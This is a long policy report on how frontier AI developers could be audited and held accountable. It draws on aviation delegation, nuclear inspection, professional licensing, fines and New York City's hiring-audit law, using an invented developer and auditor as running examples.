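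Congress kept the delegation system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and give these employees an official to consult directly. Managers who interfere with these employees can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. For new features that could cause a disaster if they failed, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the findings.

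An AI regulator could adopt the same protections if it let Larkfield's safety staff sign findings on its behalf. It would choose the staff, speak to them without their managers present and punish anyone who pressured them. But the 2020 rule on new features would leave much less to delegate in AI than in aviation, because developers often discover what a frontier model can do only after training it, whereas an aircraft door resembles earlier doors. Larkfield's staff could reasonably certify that access logs are complete, but officials would need to judge for themselves whether a new model could evade its monitors.

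### Resident inspectors and INPO

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, usually at least two to a site. They work there full-time, but the government pays them. They walk through the control room, read maintenance records and watch tests, and the plant may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. By contrast, TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced every visit to the breast implant maker PIP. The NRC limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant to stop them from growing too close to the people they check.

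Plants also have an industry inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Operators founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at each site. The team watches people work, compares their plant with the best in the industry and gives the plant a confidential grade. INPO then tells the operators' chief executives, in front of one another, how their plants did.

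Operators had good reasons to be strict with one another. After Three Mile Island, they knew that an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them and bring stricter rules even for well-run plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees captured this in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Most utilities at the time had a local monopoly, so they could share safety methods without losing customers.

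INPO could also rely on the government. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without enough effect. After the shutdown, it wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Without a regulator behind it, INPO might have gone on being ignored.

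Two sets of inspectors can both miss a fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither the NRC nor INPO had noticed the corrosion, which had been growing for years.

AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' motives. Six of them signed the White House accord, probably in part because they expected the public to blame the whole industry for recent incidents. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common way to score jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily people can find it.

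But AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineer who toured Larkfield's laboratory could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. AI companies also have reason to fear being open about faults, since Anthropic lost two products for almost three weeks after officials learned of a fault that another company had found. An AI version of INPO would need permanent inspectors, instead of staff on loan from competitors, and a rule on which findings must go to the government.

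### How AI compares

| | Drugs | Airliners | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | A molecule stays the same for decades | A new design takes years | Plants run for 40 years or more | New models every few months, with updates in between |
| Number of companies | Hundreds | Two dominant makers | Around 20 US operators | About half a dozen |
| How easily officials can measure harm | Trials count deaths and side effects, but miss rare ones | Crashes are rare, but parts fail in tests | Accidents are rare, but equipment faults are countable | Hacking skill is testable, but there is no record of catastrophes |
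| Expertise in government | Thousands of specialists | Large staff that relies on company engineers | Inspectors at every plant | A small US unit and a larger British one |

The strongest argument against copying the FDA is that its process is too slow for AI. Many models would be obsolete before a ten-month review ended, and a developer could change an approved model the next day by giving it new tools. A regulator could limit full reviews to models well beyond anything it had tested before and use short checks for updates. It would then need a reliable way to tell a large advance from a small one. One source told Axios that the US government's definition of a frontier model amounts to "you know what I mean", so its secret framework apparently lacks a reliable way to do this.

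The small number of frontier AI developers favours direct inspection by government. The FAA delegates to companies partly because an airliner has a vast number of parts. A government could place a resident team of ten officials at each of half a dozen frontier developers for less than many agencies spend on office space. Finding 60 people who understand frontier training and don't already work for a developer would be harder than paying for them.

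### Public testers or private auditors

The first argument for public testers is security. Government agencies already hold the classified knowledge that some weapons tests need, and giving such a test to a private auditor creates another copy that someone could steal.

Supporters also argue that only a government has the legitimacy to decide what risks the public should bear. Larkfield can replace its auditor but not its government. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants AI oversight "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

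The current US arrangements do badly on this count. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objects to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)). The advocacy group ARI (2026) and 27 others warned in an open letter that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller laboratories and lead to regulatory capture. The signatories, who include Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, accept that some details may need to stay secret. The government could keep its test questions secret while publishing who runs the tests, which models qualify and how a developer can challenge a result.

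Officials can also use testing to punish a company. In *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute says the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic. Ten days later, the government restricted Anthropic's models while the two were in court over a Pentagon contract. There is no proof that the restrictions were connected to the court dispute, but the public can't rule it out because the order is unpublished. The NSA, which decides which models need review, was also using Mythos 5, making it a customer of a company it reviews.

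Supporters of private auditors first argue that governments struggle to match industry pay. Most US civil servants on the standard pay scale earn less than $200,000 a year, far below what a frontier developer offers an experienced researcher. Government hiring can also be slow. The US Tech Force, a recruitment scheme for technical staff launched in December 2025, had brought in only ten people by late May, according to Defense One. A private auditor faces neither problem and can open an office abroad as demand grows.

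These are good reasons to use private firms for routine work, but the pay gap is a weaker argument than it seems. Britain's institute has recruited researchers from leading laboratories, partly by giving them a budget, computing power and models to study before anyone else. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, including benefits and overheads, and leave nothing for computing. Congress could fix that for far less than it would cost to create an agency like the FDA. Anthropic has offered the government computing power and its own staff for testing, which would be useful but would make the testers depend on the company they test.

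*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of checks to find a principle for dividing the work between government and private bodies. Most of the systems were American, and they included those for aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, company accounts, medical software and radio devices. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, the risks were uncertain and failures could badly harm outsiders. They also did more in industries with few companies. By contrast, private bodies collected and judged the evidence for radio devices, because there are too many devices for officials to test.

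From this, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first assesses how critical an audit is under the four conditions, then considers who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, and finally picks the auditor that fits. For frontier AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing models for the most serious risks, especially where testers need access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could examine a company's management and security and test models from the outside. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

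Their method can't show who does the work best, since it only records who does it in each industry. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's employees made many of the compliance findings for the 737 MAX. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of the four conditions from historical chance, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

The recommendation on security audits is the least convincing. Stein and colleagues describe these audits as sensitive, which by their own reasoning favours a public body, but assign them mainly to private firms because the methods are well established. Larkfield's claim about its weights suggests a better way to divide the work. A private firm could check that two employees approve every copy and that the alarms work on every machine. A public body could judge whether those defences would stop a foreign intelligence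 service, because the people who know what that service can do are in government.

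## Licensing individual auditors and engineers

In an invented example, auditor Maya Holt leads the firm Aldermoor's audit of the AI developer Larkfield and leaves a failed test out of the report. A government that licenses only firms can punish Aldermoor, but Holt could join a rival and lead its next audit. Professions such as medicine prevent this with a register of individuals. Anyone removed from it loses the right to do the work, whoever employs them.

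### How a profession controls its members

A licensing law starts by reserving a title or a type of work for members of the profession. In Britain, only people on the architects' register may call themselves architects, but anyone may design a building. American states go further with accountants, allowing only those with a license to sign an audit of a company's accounts. Protecting a title helps customers find qualified people, but unqualified people can still do the work unless the law reserves that too.

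If AI auditing were protected work, Holt would have to pass an examination and spend a year or two working under a registered auditor. She would then have to complete some training every year and follow a code of conduct, which might forbid her to omit results that weaken her conclusion. If a Larkfield engineer noticed the missing test, he could complain to the body that keeps the register. Its staff would investigate, and a panel would hear both sides and could warn Holt, suspend her or remove her from the register.

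### One complaint to the General Medical Council

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register of doctors, which had about 410,000 names in 2025. When a complaint arrives, staff decide whether it raises questions about the doctor's fitness to practise that are serious enough to investigate. If so, they collect medical records, witness statements and expert reports, and ask the doctor to comment. Two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, then review the evidence. They send a case to a tribunal only if there is a "realistic prospect" of showing that the doctor's fitness is impaired enough to justify action, according to *Fitness to practise (FTP) procedures*, a guide from the MDU, which defends doctors. The tribunal service operates separately from the GMC's investigators.

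James Gilbert, a transplant surgeon in Oxford, faced allegations about his conduct towards six colleagues between 2009 and 2022 (Clyde & Co, *Sanctions in regulatory proceedings*, 2026). In August 2024 a tribunal found that he had sexually harassed colleagues, abused his position and behaved in a racist way, and suspended him for eight months. The GMC appealed, considering this too lenient, and in April 2025 the High Court lengthened the suspension to 12 months (Doctors' Association UK, *DAUK responds to High Court review of surgeon's suspension*, 2025). The association had wanted him struck off. The GMC appealed again to have him struck off, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in February 2026 (Kingsley Napley, 2026). By then the suspension had expired, and Gilbert was free to work.

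The General Medical Council's *Fitness to Practise Annual Statistics Report 2025* (2026) shows that few complaints reach a tribunal. Its figures count decisions made during 2025, so they do not follow one group of complaints from start to finish.

| Stage | Decisions in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Complaints assessed | 13,465 |
| Full investigations opened | 997 |
| Cases that examiners sent to a tribunal | 184 |
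| Tribunal cases concluded | 160 |
| Doctors suspended | 68 |
| Doctors struck off | 48 |

Members of the public made about 80% of the complaints. AI auditors would probably attract far fewer, because the public rarely sees their work and a developer has no reason to report an auditor who was too lenient. A register of AI auditors could not rely on complaints, so it would need inspectors to refer cases to it.

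It would also have to act faster than the GMC. The median case took 95 weeks from referral to final hearing, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *General Medical Council Performance Review 2024/25*. Holt could lead several more audits in that time. The GMC handles urgent risks by asking a tribunal for an interim order, which restricts a doctor before anyone has proved the allegations. In 2025 tribunals suspended 55 doctors this way and imposed conditions on another 229. An AI register would need the same power, with regular reviews to protect auditors from false accusations.

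Registers also work badly across borders. In October 2025 it emerged that some doctors restricted by foreign regulators were practising freely in Britain. The GMC had not known about 27 of the 92 cases identified. AI auditors can work remotely for foreign developers, so a national register could easily omit a ban imposed in another country.

### Why the General Medical Council has an overseer

A profession that disciplines its own members may be too lenient. After a court convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of drug offences in 1976, Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) only sent him a warning letter. A public inquiry later estimated that Shipman murdered about 250 patients, most of them after that letter. The inquiry found that the GMC had too often put doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety, although nobody could have predicted the murders from the drug offences.

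By then the government had created an overseer, now called the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), in response to another inquiry, into children's heart surgery in Bristol. Over about four years, 30 to 35 more babies had died there than at a typical hospital unit. The PSA began work in 2003, and Parliament extended its role after the Shipman inquiry. It reviews the performance of ten health and social care regulators every year and checks every final decision of their disciplinary panels. If a decision does too little to protect the public, the PSA can take it to the High Court.

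The Professional Standards Authority's *An overview of our work and its contribution to protecting the public* reports that the PSA checked 12,001 decisions in the three years to March 2019, examined 711 in detail and appealed against 31. One appeal concerned a dental nurse at a practice that reused surgical gloves on different patients. She had also been dishonest with investigators, but a panel let her keep working under conditions. After the PSA appealed, her regulator agreed to strike her off. This oversight cost about £2.84 a year for each registered professional, which is cheap even if it corrects only a few decisions.

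The PSA cannot simply replace a panel's view with its own. When it joined the GMC's appeals in the Gilbert case, the Court of Appeal cautioned both bodies against appealing over matters of judgment, according to Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects appeals by the GMC and PSA*.

### Accountants and engineers in the United States

In the United States, state boards of accountancy license accountants as individuals, after a four-part examination and at least a year's experience, and usually require about 40 hours of training a year. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies. An inspection of Aldermoor could show whether the firm gave Holt enough time for the audit, which her examination results would not, but the inspection would not stop her from working elsewhere. The PCAOB can bar an accountant from auditing listed companies, but only a state board can take away the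 licence needed to audit private ones.

Publicly naming individual auditors may also improve their work, though the evidence is mixed. In the late 2000s Britain began requiring the partner in charge to sign the audit report by name. Carcello and Li (2013) found that audit quality and fees rose afterwards. The United States has required firms to name the partner on a separate form since 2017, and Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little sign that this improved audits.

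Professional engineers take responsibility for a design by putting their seal on the drawings. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A change to the rods that held up the walkways had doubled the load on a critical connection, and the engineers had approved the change without calculating whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who managed the project. The engineers blamed the steel fabricator, but a court ruled that they could not delegate responsibility for the connection.

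However, most states don't require a licence for engineers who design products for their employer, so an engineer can help design an airliner at Boeing without one. An engineer training a model at Larkfield is in much the same position.

### Whether licensing improves the work

Licensing can keep out incompetent people, but it also protects license holders from competition. In 2015 the White House and two federal departments reviewed the research and found that stricter licensing improved quality in only two of 12 studies, while prices were higher in nine of 11.

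The closest evidence for AI auditing comes from the licensing of accountants. From the 1980s, US states raised the education requirement, one after another, from roughly four years of university to five. Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used the differences in timing to measure the effect. The number of new candidates fell by about 15%, and the profession lost strong candidates as well as weak ones. Accountants who qualified under the stricter rule did no better in their careers than those who had not needed the extra year. Since 2025, many states have let candidates replace that year with more work experience.

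Other studies cover a wider range of jobs. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared the same occupations in US states that license them to different degrees, and estimated that licensing raises wages by 15% and cuts employment by 29%. Farronato and colleagues (2024) found that on a website where Americans hire people for home repairs, stricter licensing came with higher prices and less competition, but customers were no more satisfied.

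Both studies measure quality by what customers think or are willing to pay. That measure would miss most of the benefit of a good AI audit, because the people a cyberattack would harm do not hire the auditor. Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured deaths instead, comparing American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. They found that licensing cut deaths of mothers in childbirth by around 7%. Many midwives then had little formal training, so even a basic requirement could help.

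AI auditing today is more like midwifery in 1900 than modern accounting, because anyone can offer the service and a bad audit could hurt many people. This is a reason to give auditors a short test of the skills they need, but not to require a particular degree, which would shrink a field that already has too few qualified people.

### Britain's plan for an AI assurance profession

The British government has chosen to build an AI assurance profession gradually. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares certifying or registering individuals with certifying audit methods and accrediting firms. The government favours certifying or registering individuals in the near term because it considers the market too immature for the other approaches to deliver their full benefits. But it warns that creating a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature". It wants a voluntary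 code of ethics and a list of required skills first, followed by a certification or registration scheme that could start with auditors.

In June 2026 it gave this work to a group led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. The group also includes UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. According to BCS's *AI assurance*, the group should produce the code, the skills framework and a registration process in its first year. The government has since announced the break-up of the department that set up the group (UK government, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026), which could slow the work.

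A voluntary register would not stop Holt from auditing after it removed her. It could still be useful if large customers trusted the body that ran it and hired only registered auditors. The PSA is a precedent, because it also accredits voluntary registers of health workers whom no law regulates. In 2018/19 it accredited 26 such registers, which covered about 88,000 practitioners. A similar check on a register of AI auditors would be sensible, especially if auditors' own fees paid for it.

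People can already earn certificates in AI auditing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists the Institute of Internal Auditors and ISACA, an association of technology auditors, among the organisations that certify individuals. In 2025 ISACA introduced an AI audit credential, with a multiple-choice exam, for people who already hold an established audit qualification. The exam can show whether Holt understands how to plan an audit, but not whether she can get a model to reveal a dangerous ability. According to the British roadmap, the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Most firms train their own auditors.

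In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They found no widely used standards and recommended formal evaluation of auditors, possibly including accreditation. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported that the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

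### Whether to license auditors or engineers

BCS's *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK* recommends making registration compulsory for all technology jobs in the public sector, which goes well beyond auditors. The Engineering Council reports that in a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 82% thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered. But BCS already sells professional registration and would gain from making it compulsory, and public support may fall once people know what it would cost.

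The main argument for licensing engineers is that they can prevent a fault, whereas an auditor can only find it later. The Larkfield researcher, for example, could have avoided putting a second copy of the weights on unguarded machines, a mistake that Holt might not discover. But a fault in a frontier model may be harder to trace to one person than the Hyatt collapse, which Missouri could trace to a drawing and the engineer whose seal was on it. Hundreds of people may contribute to a model, and its most dangerous behaviour can emerge from training without anyone having designed it. A compulsory licence would also keep out self-taught researchers, and a developer could avoid it by moving the work abroad.

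Lead auditors are easy to identify, and Illinois already requires them to sign their reports, but there is no register they can be removed from. Licensing them would add a serious personal penalty and affect few people, so it is a better place to start than licensing engineers.

Developers could still have one licensed person who is responsible for specific claims. Under EU law, a drug maker must employ a "qualified person" who certifies every batch of medicine before sale. Larkfield's equivalent might certify that the company had run every required test and that its alarms covered every machine holding the weights. Like the Boeing employees who act for the aviation regulator, this person would need protection from managers who wanted a quick signature.

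### What a personal duty adds

A licensed professional can refuse an instruction by saying that obeying it would end their career. That is easier to defend, and harder for a manager to dismiss, than an appeal to conscience, which is usually all that other employees have. Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, said professionalism includes moments when "you're required to challenge something, even if doing so is awkward" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The American code of the National Society of Professional Engineers goes further by requiring engineers to tell their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules them and endangers life.

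Some people who work on AI already have duties of this kind. The *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026) from CCAB, a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, reminds accountants that their ethical obligations apply when they develop, deploy or use AI.

A duty to speak up achieves little if it only requires engineers to tell their employer. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard how strongly they objected. In Bristol, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin raised concerns about the heart surgery for years, then left for Australia after struggling to find work in Britain. Larkfield's engineers would need a way to report directly to a regulator and legal protection for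 doing so.

Auditors also promise to keep their clients' secrets, which can prevent them from reporting what they find. An early version of California's auditor registry bill let auditors answer official inquiries but gave them no general right to approach a regulator on their own initiative, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If Holt found that Larkfield was hiding a dangerous model, she might have had to wait for an official to ask. A law that creates a duty to report needs to override confidentiality agreements.

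### Examinations in a field that keeps changing

Professions tend to revise their rules slowly, but an exam on how to test AI models could be out of date within a year. Britain's Architects Registration Board proposed a new code of conduct in 2024, and had last substantially changed the old one in 2011, according to its *Consultation on the Architects Code of Conduct and Practice Analysis Report*.

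Low demand can also end an examination. In 2013 the organisation that writes the American engineering examinations introduced one for software engineers. Only 81 people had taken it when the organisation dropped it in 2019, partly because most software engineers could work without a licence. An AI examination would probably attract too few candidates as well, unless a law or large customers required it.

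Some of what an auditor needs to know changes slowly. Holt would always need to know how to choose a fair sample, recognise a conflict of interest and state the limits of her evidence. One examination could cover these subjects for life. She could also have to pass a separate, new practical test every year, which could use the same kind of planted flaw as an inspector's exercises for audit firms. Airline pilots similarly keep their licences for decades but return to the simulator regularly, and they need a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft.

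The people best able to write the practical test probably work for frontier developers. They could help design it, but the body that keeps the register should choose the flaws that candidates must find and keep them secret. Otherwise, a developer could learn exactly what its auditors had practised looking for.

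## Penalties, liability and other reasons to comply

In its six-month audit, the invented firm Aldermoor found that one of Larkfield's business partners was using a preview of Larkfield's AI with no filter, and that 9% of requests for help with cyberattacks succeeded. Larkfield could ignore the report, and whether it restores the filter depends largely on what it would lose by leaving it off.

### From publication to a ban on release

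The table lists five possible responses to a bad audit, from the mildest to the most severe, and suggests who should control each.

| Response | Who should decide | How Larkfield could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the finding | The auditor, with a regulator settling disputes over redactions | Correct factual errors first and publish a reply |
| A deadline for repairs | The regulator | Ask for more time or propose another remedy |
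| A fine | The regulator, or a court at its request | A hearing beforehand and an appeal to a court |
| Loss of certification | The certifier | Appeal to people who took no part in the audit, then complain to the accreditor |
| A ban on release | A public authority | A court hearing within days |

Publishing findings is quick and cheap, but AI companies often leave serious ones unanswered, so publication needs to come with a deadline for fixing the problem. An AI regulator should set each deadline to suit the fault. The 12 months that the PCAOB allows accounting firms would be far too long for a missing filter, which Larkfield could probably restore in a day.

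Aldermoor should not impose fines itself. It would be reluctant to punish a client it depends on, and a firm that also worked for Larkfield's rivals might be too eager to punish Larkfield. But a certifier needs the power to withdraw its certificate. Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies must give reasons for a withdrawal and offer an appeal, and a company can keep its certificate by correcting the fault in time.

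A ban could put a small developer out of business, so a public authority should decide whether to impose one. In an emergency the authority might have to act before holding a hearing, but it should then publish its reasons and defend them in court. When the US government forced Anthropic to shut off two models in June 2026, it published neither the order nor the legal basis for it.

### Fines compared with revenue

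The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's highest fines, 7% or €35 million, are for banned uses of AI such as social scoring. Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Levi and colleagues list failure to have the required audit as one such violation. The draft Great American AI Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its framework rules.

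The table shows these limits as a share of yearly revenue for developers of three sizes. The smallest is roughly at the threshold for the Illinois audit.

| Maximum fine | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $5 billion | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | About 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Illinois, one repeat violation | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| Federal draft, 30 days | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
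| Federal draft, a full year | 73% | 7.3% | 0.73% |

Fixed fines matter least to the richest companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every half hour. Illinois's limit for a first violation is no higher than Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate of the cost of an audit at their second assurance level, so a developer that cared only about money might skip the audit and risk the fine. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, but the total would still be small for a company of that size.

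Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of revenue, but one of the largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was only about 1% of the company's revenue.

A ban can cost a developer far more than a fine. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in almost $14 million a day. If a ban took a product that brings in half of that off the market for three weeks, the developer would lose more than $140 million in revenue. A regulator that could choose only between a trivial fine and a ban might do nothing about moderately serious faults.

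The European Commission must give a developer a chance to respond before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In Illinois, the attorney general has to sue, so a court decides on any penalty from the start. But nobody else can enforce the Illinois law, so a violation will go unpunished if the attorney general's office lacks the time or expertise to pursue it.

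### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires AI audits but does little to enforce the requirement. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software favours each group. If the software advances 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 48% divided by 60%, or 0.8. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 without breaking it, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

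For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might, about five months after the law took effect. Only 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two shops buy the same program. One rejects everyone who scores below 60, while the other has a manager consider the score alongside an interview that counts for more. Only the first shop needs an audit, but a job seeker cannot tell which shop that is. Other employers might use no such software, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit on an obscure page.

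Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They found that 5% of employers visibly complied, but nobody can calculate the share that broke the law.

Employers also had a reason to keep bad results secret. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff win. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports from the student search were above 0.8. These good results might mean that the software is fair, or that employers with worse results decided not to publish them.

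Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so this gap does not prove that violations are widespread either.

Many of the audits also lacked information about applicants' race or sex, which can hide bias. In the example above, suppose the software had also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex. The true ratio would be 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8. The researchers found that missing data could often hide ratios below 0.8. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, and the city kept no public collection of audits, so earlier results could disappear.

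### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to fill that gap, and had received few complaints about employers (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

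The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, attributed the lack of complaints partly to the city's hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

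The comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. The department had not followed its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Since all 32 companies had published something, the review also left out employers that had ignored the law completely.

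Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that it does. In its reply, the department said it relied mainly on complaints because it lacked resources, which supports the comptroller's view.

The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits. It promised to track complaints properly and ask for demonstrations of hiring software. But it refused to look for violations beyond those in complaints, study why complaints were so rare, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found.

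According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained more money and staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is unclear whether this has led to any penalties under Local Law 144. More investigators could find out how employers use their software, but the law's narrow definition of what it covers would remain.

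Illinois should find it easier to identify who needs an audit, because whether its law applies depends on a developer's revenue and computing power rather than on how much a manager relies on a score. From January 2027, large frontier developers must also give the state their details every year, which should make a missing company easier to notice. The law protects employees who report violations and lets the state charge developers for the cost of administering it. Illinois officials will still need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit, which New York's officials lacked.

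### Whether certification should protect a developer in court

Governments can also reward developers for being audited. California's SB 813 originally offered certified developers protection from lawsuits, but legislators weakened it in stages.

| Text | Effect if a certified AI system injured someone |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version | Certification would defeat the claim unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional |
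| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The court would presume that the developer had taken due care, unless it found evidence to the contrary |
| Law of September 2026 | The audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

The March version gave the broadest protection from liability because it also covered businesses that used a certified system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its self-driving cars but sends them out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not win damages from the company or the developer.

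The April amendment protected only developers, and its protection was much weaker. Plaintiffs in negligence cases normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so a presumption they could rebut with evidence might have changed few outcomes. It could still have helped developers get weak claims dismissed sooner.

Supporters wanted a reward strong enough to bring developers into a voluntary scheme. A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that the scheme would also give companies more legal certainty. Without that certainty, Larkfield might pay for an audit, follow all the auditor's advice and still lose a lawsuit because a jury thought it should have done something else.

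The committee's analysis objected that certified developers would have little reason to keep looking for new dangers. Businesses using a certified system might also avoid investigating its faults, because knowing about them could make any resulting harm look intentional. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, had its own interest in it. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations would qualify as certifiers, and that it was one of them.

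Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue companies, argued that courts could already consider whether a developer had followed good standards. Its members would lose business if lawsuits against developers became harder to win, but the law supports its argument. In 1932, a federal appeals court found tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be careless.

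Government approval sometimes gives companies stronger protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration's full approval of a medical device prevents many lawsuits over its safety. But the agency spent an average of about 1,200 hours reviewing each application for full approval. A private certifier that competes for clients and follows no settled standard has done much less to justify that protection.

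California's final wording is therefore a sensible but flawed compromise. According to the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the relevant fact is that an audit "has been performed" in line with an identified standard, so Larkfield could cite the audit even if Aldermoor had found serious faults. The victim's lawyers would presumably ask for the report, which could show that Larkfield knew about the missing filter and did nothing.

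This could discourage voluntary audits, because a developer that never looked for faults would create less evidence against itself. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practice and victims still have a remedy. For example, a law could stop Larkfield from suing Aldermoor for testing Larkfield's safeguards, while leaving Larkfield responsible for any harm its AI caused.

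### When the auditor is careless

If Aldermoor had missed the unfiltered preview because nobody checked the list of partners, Larkfield might sue it for breach of contract. The victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to sue, because they never hired Aldermoor.

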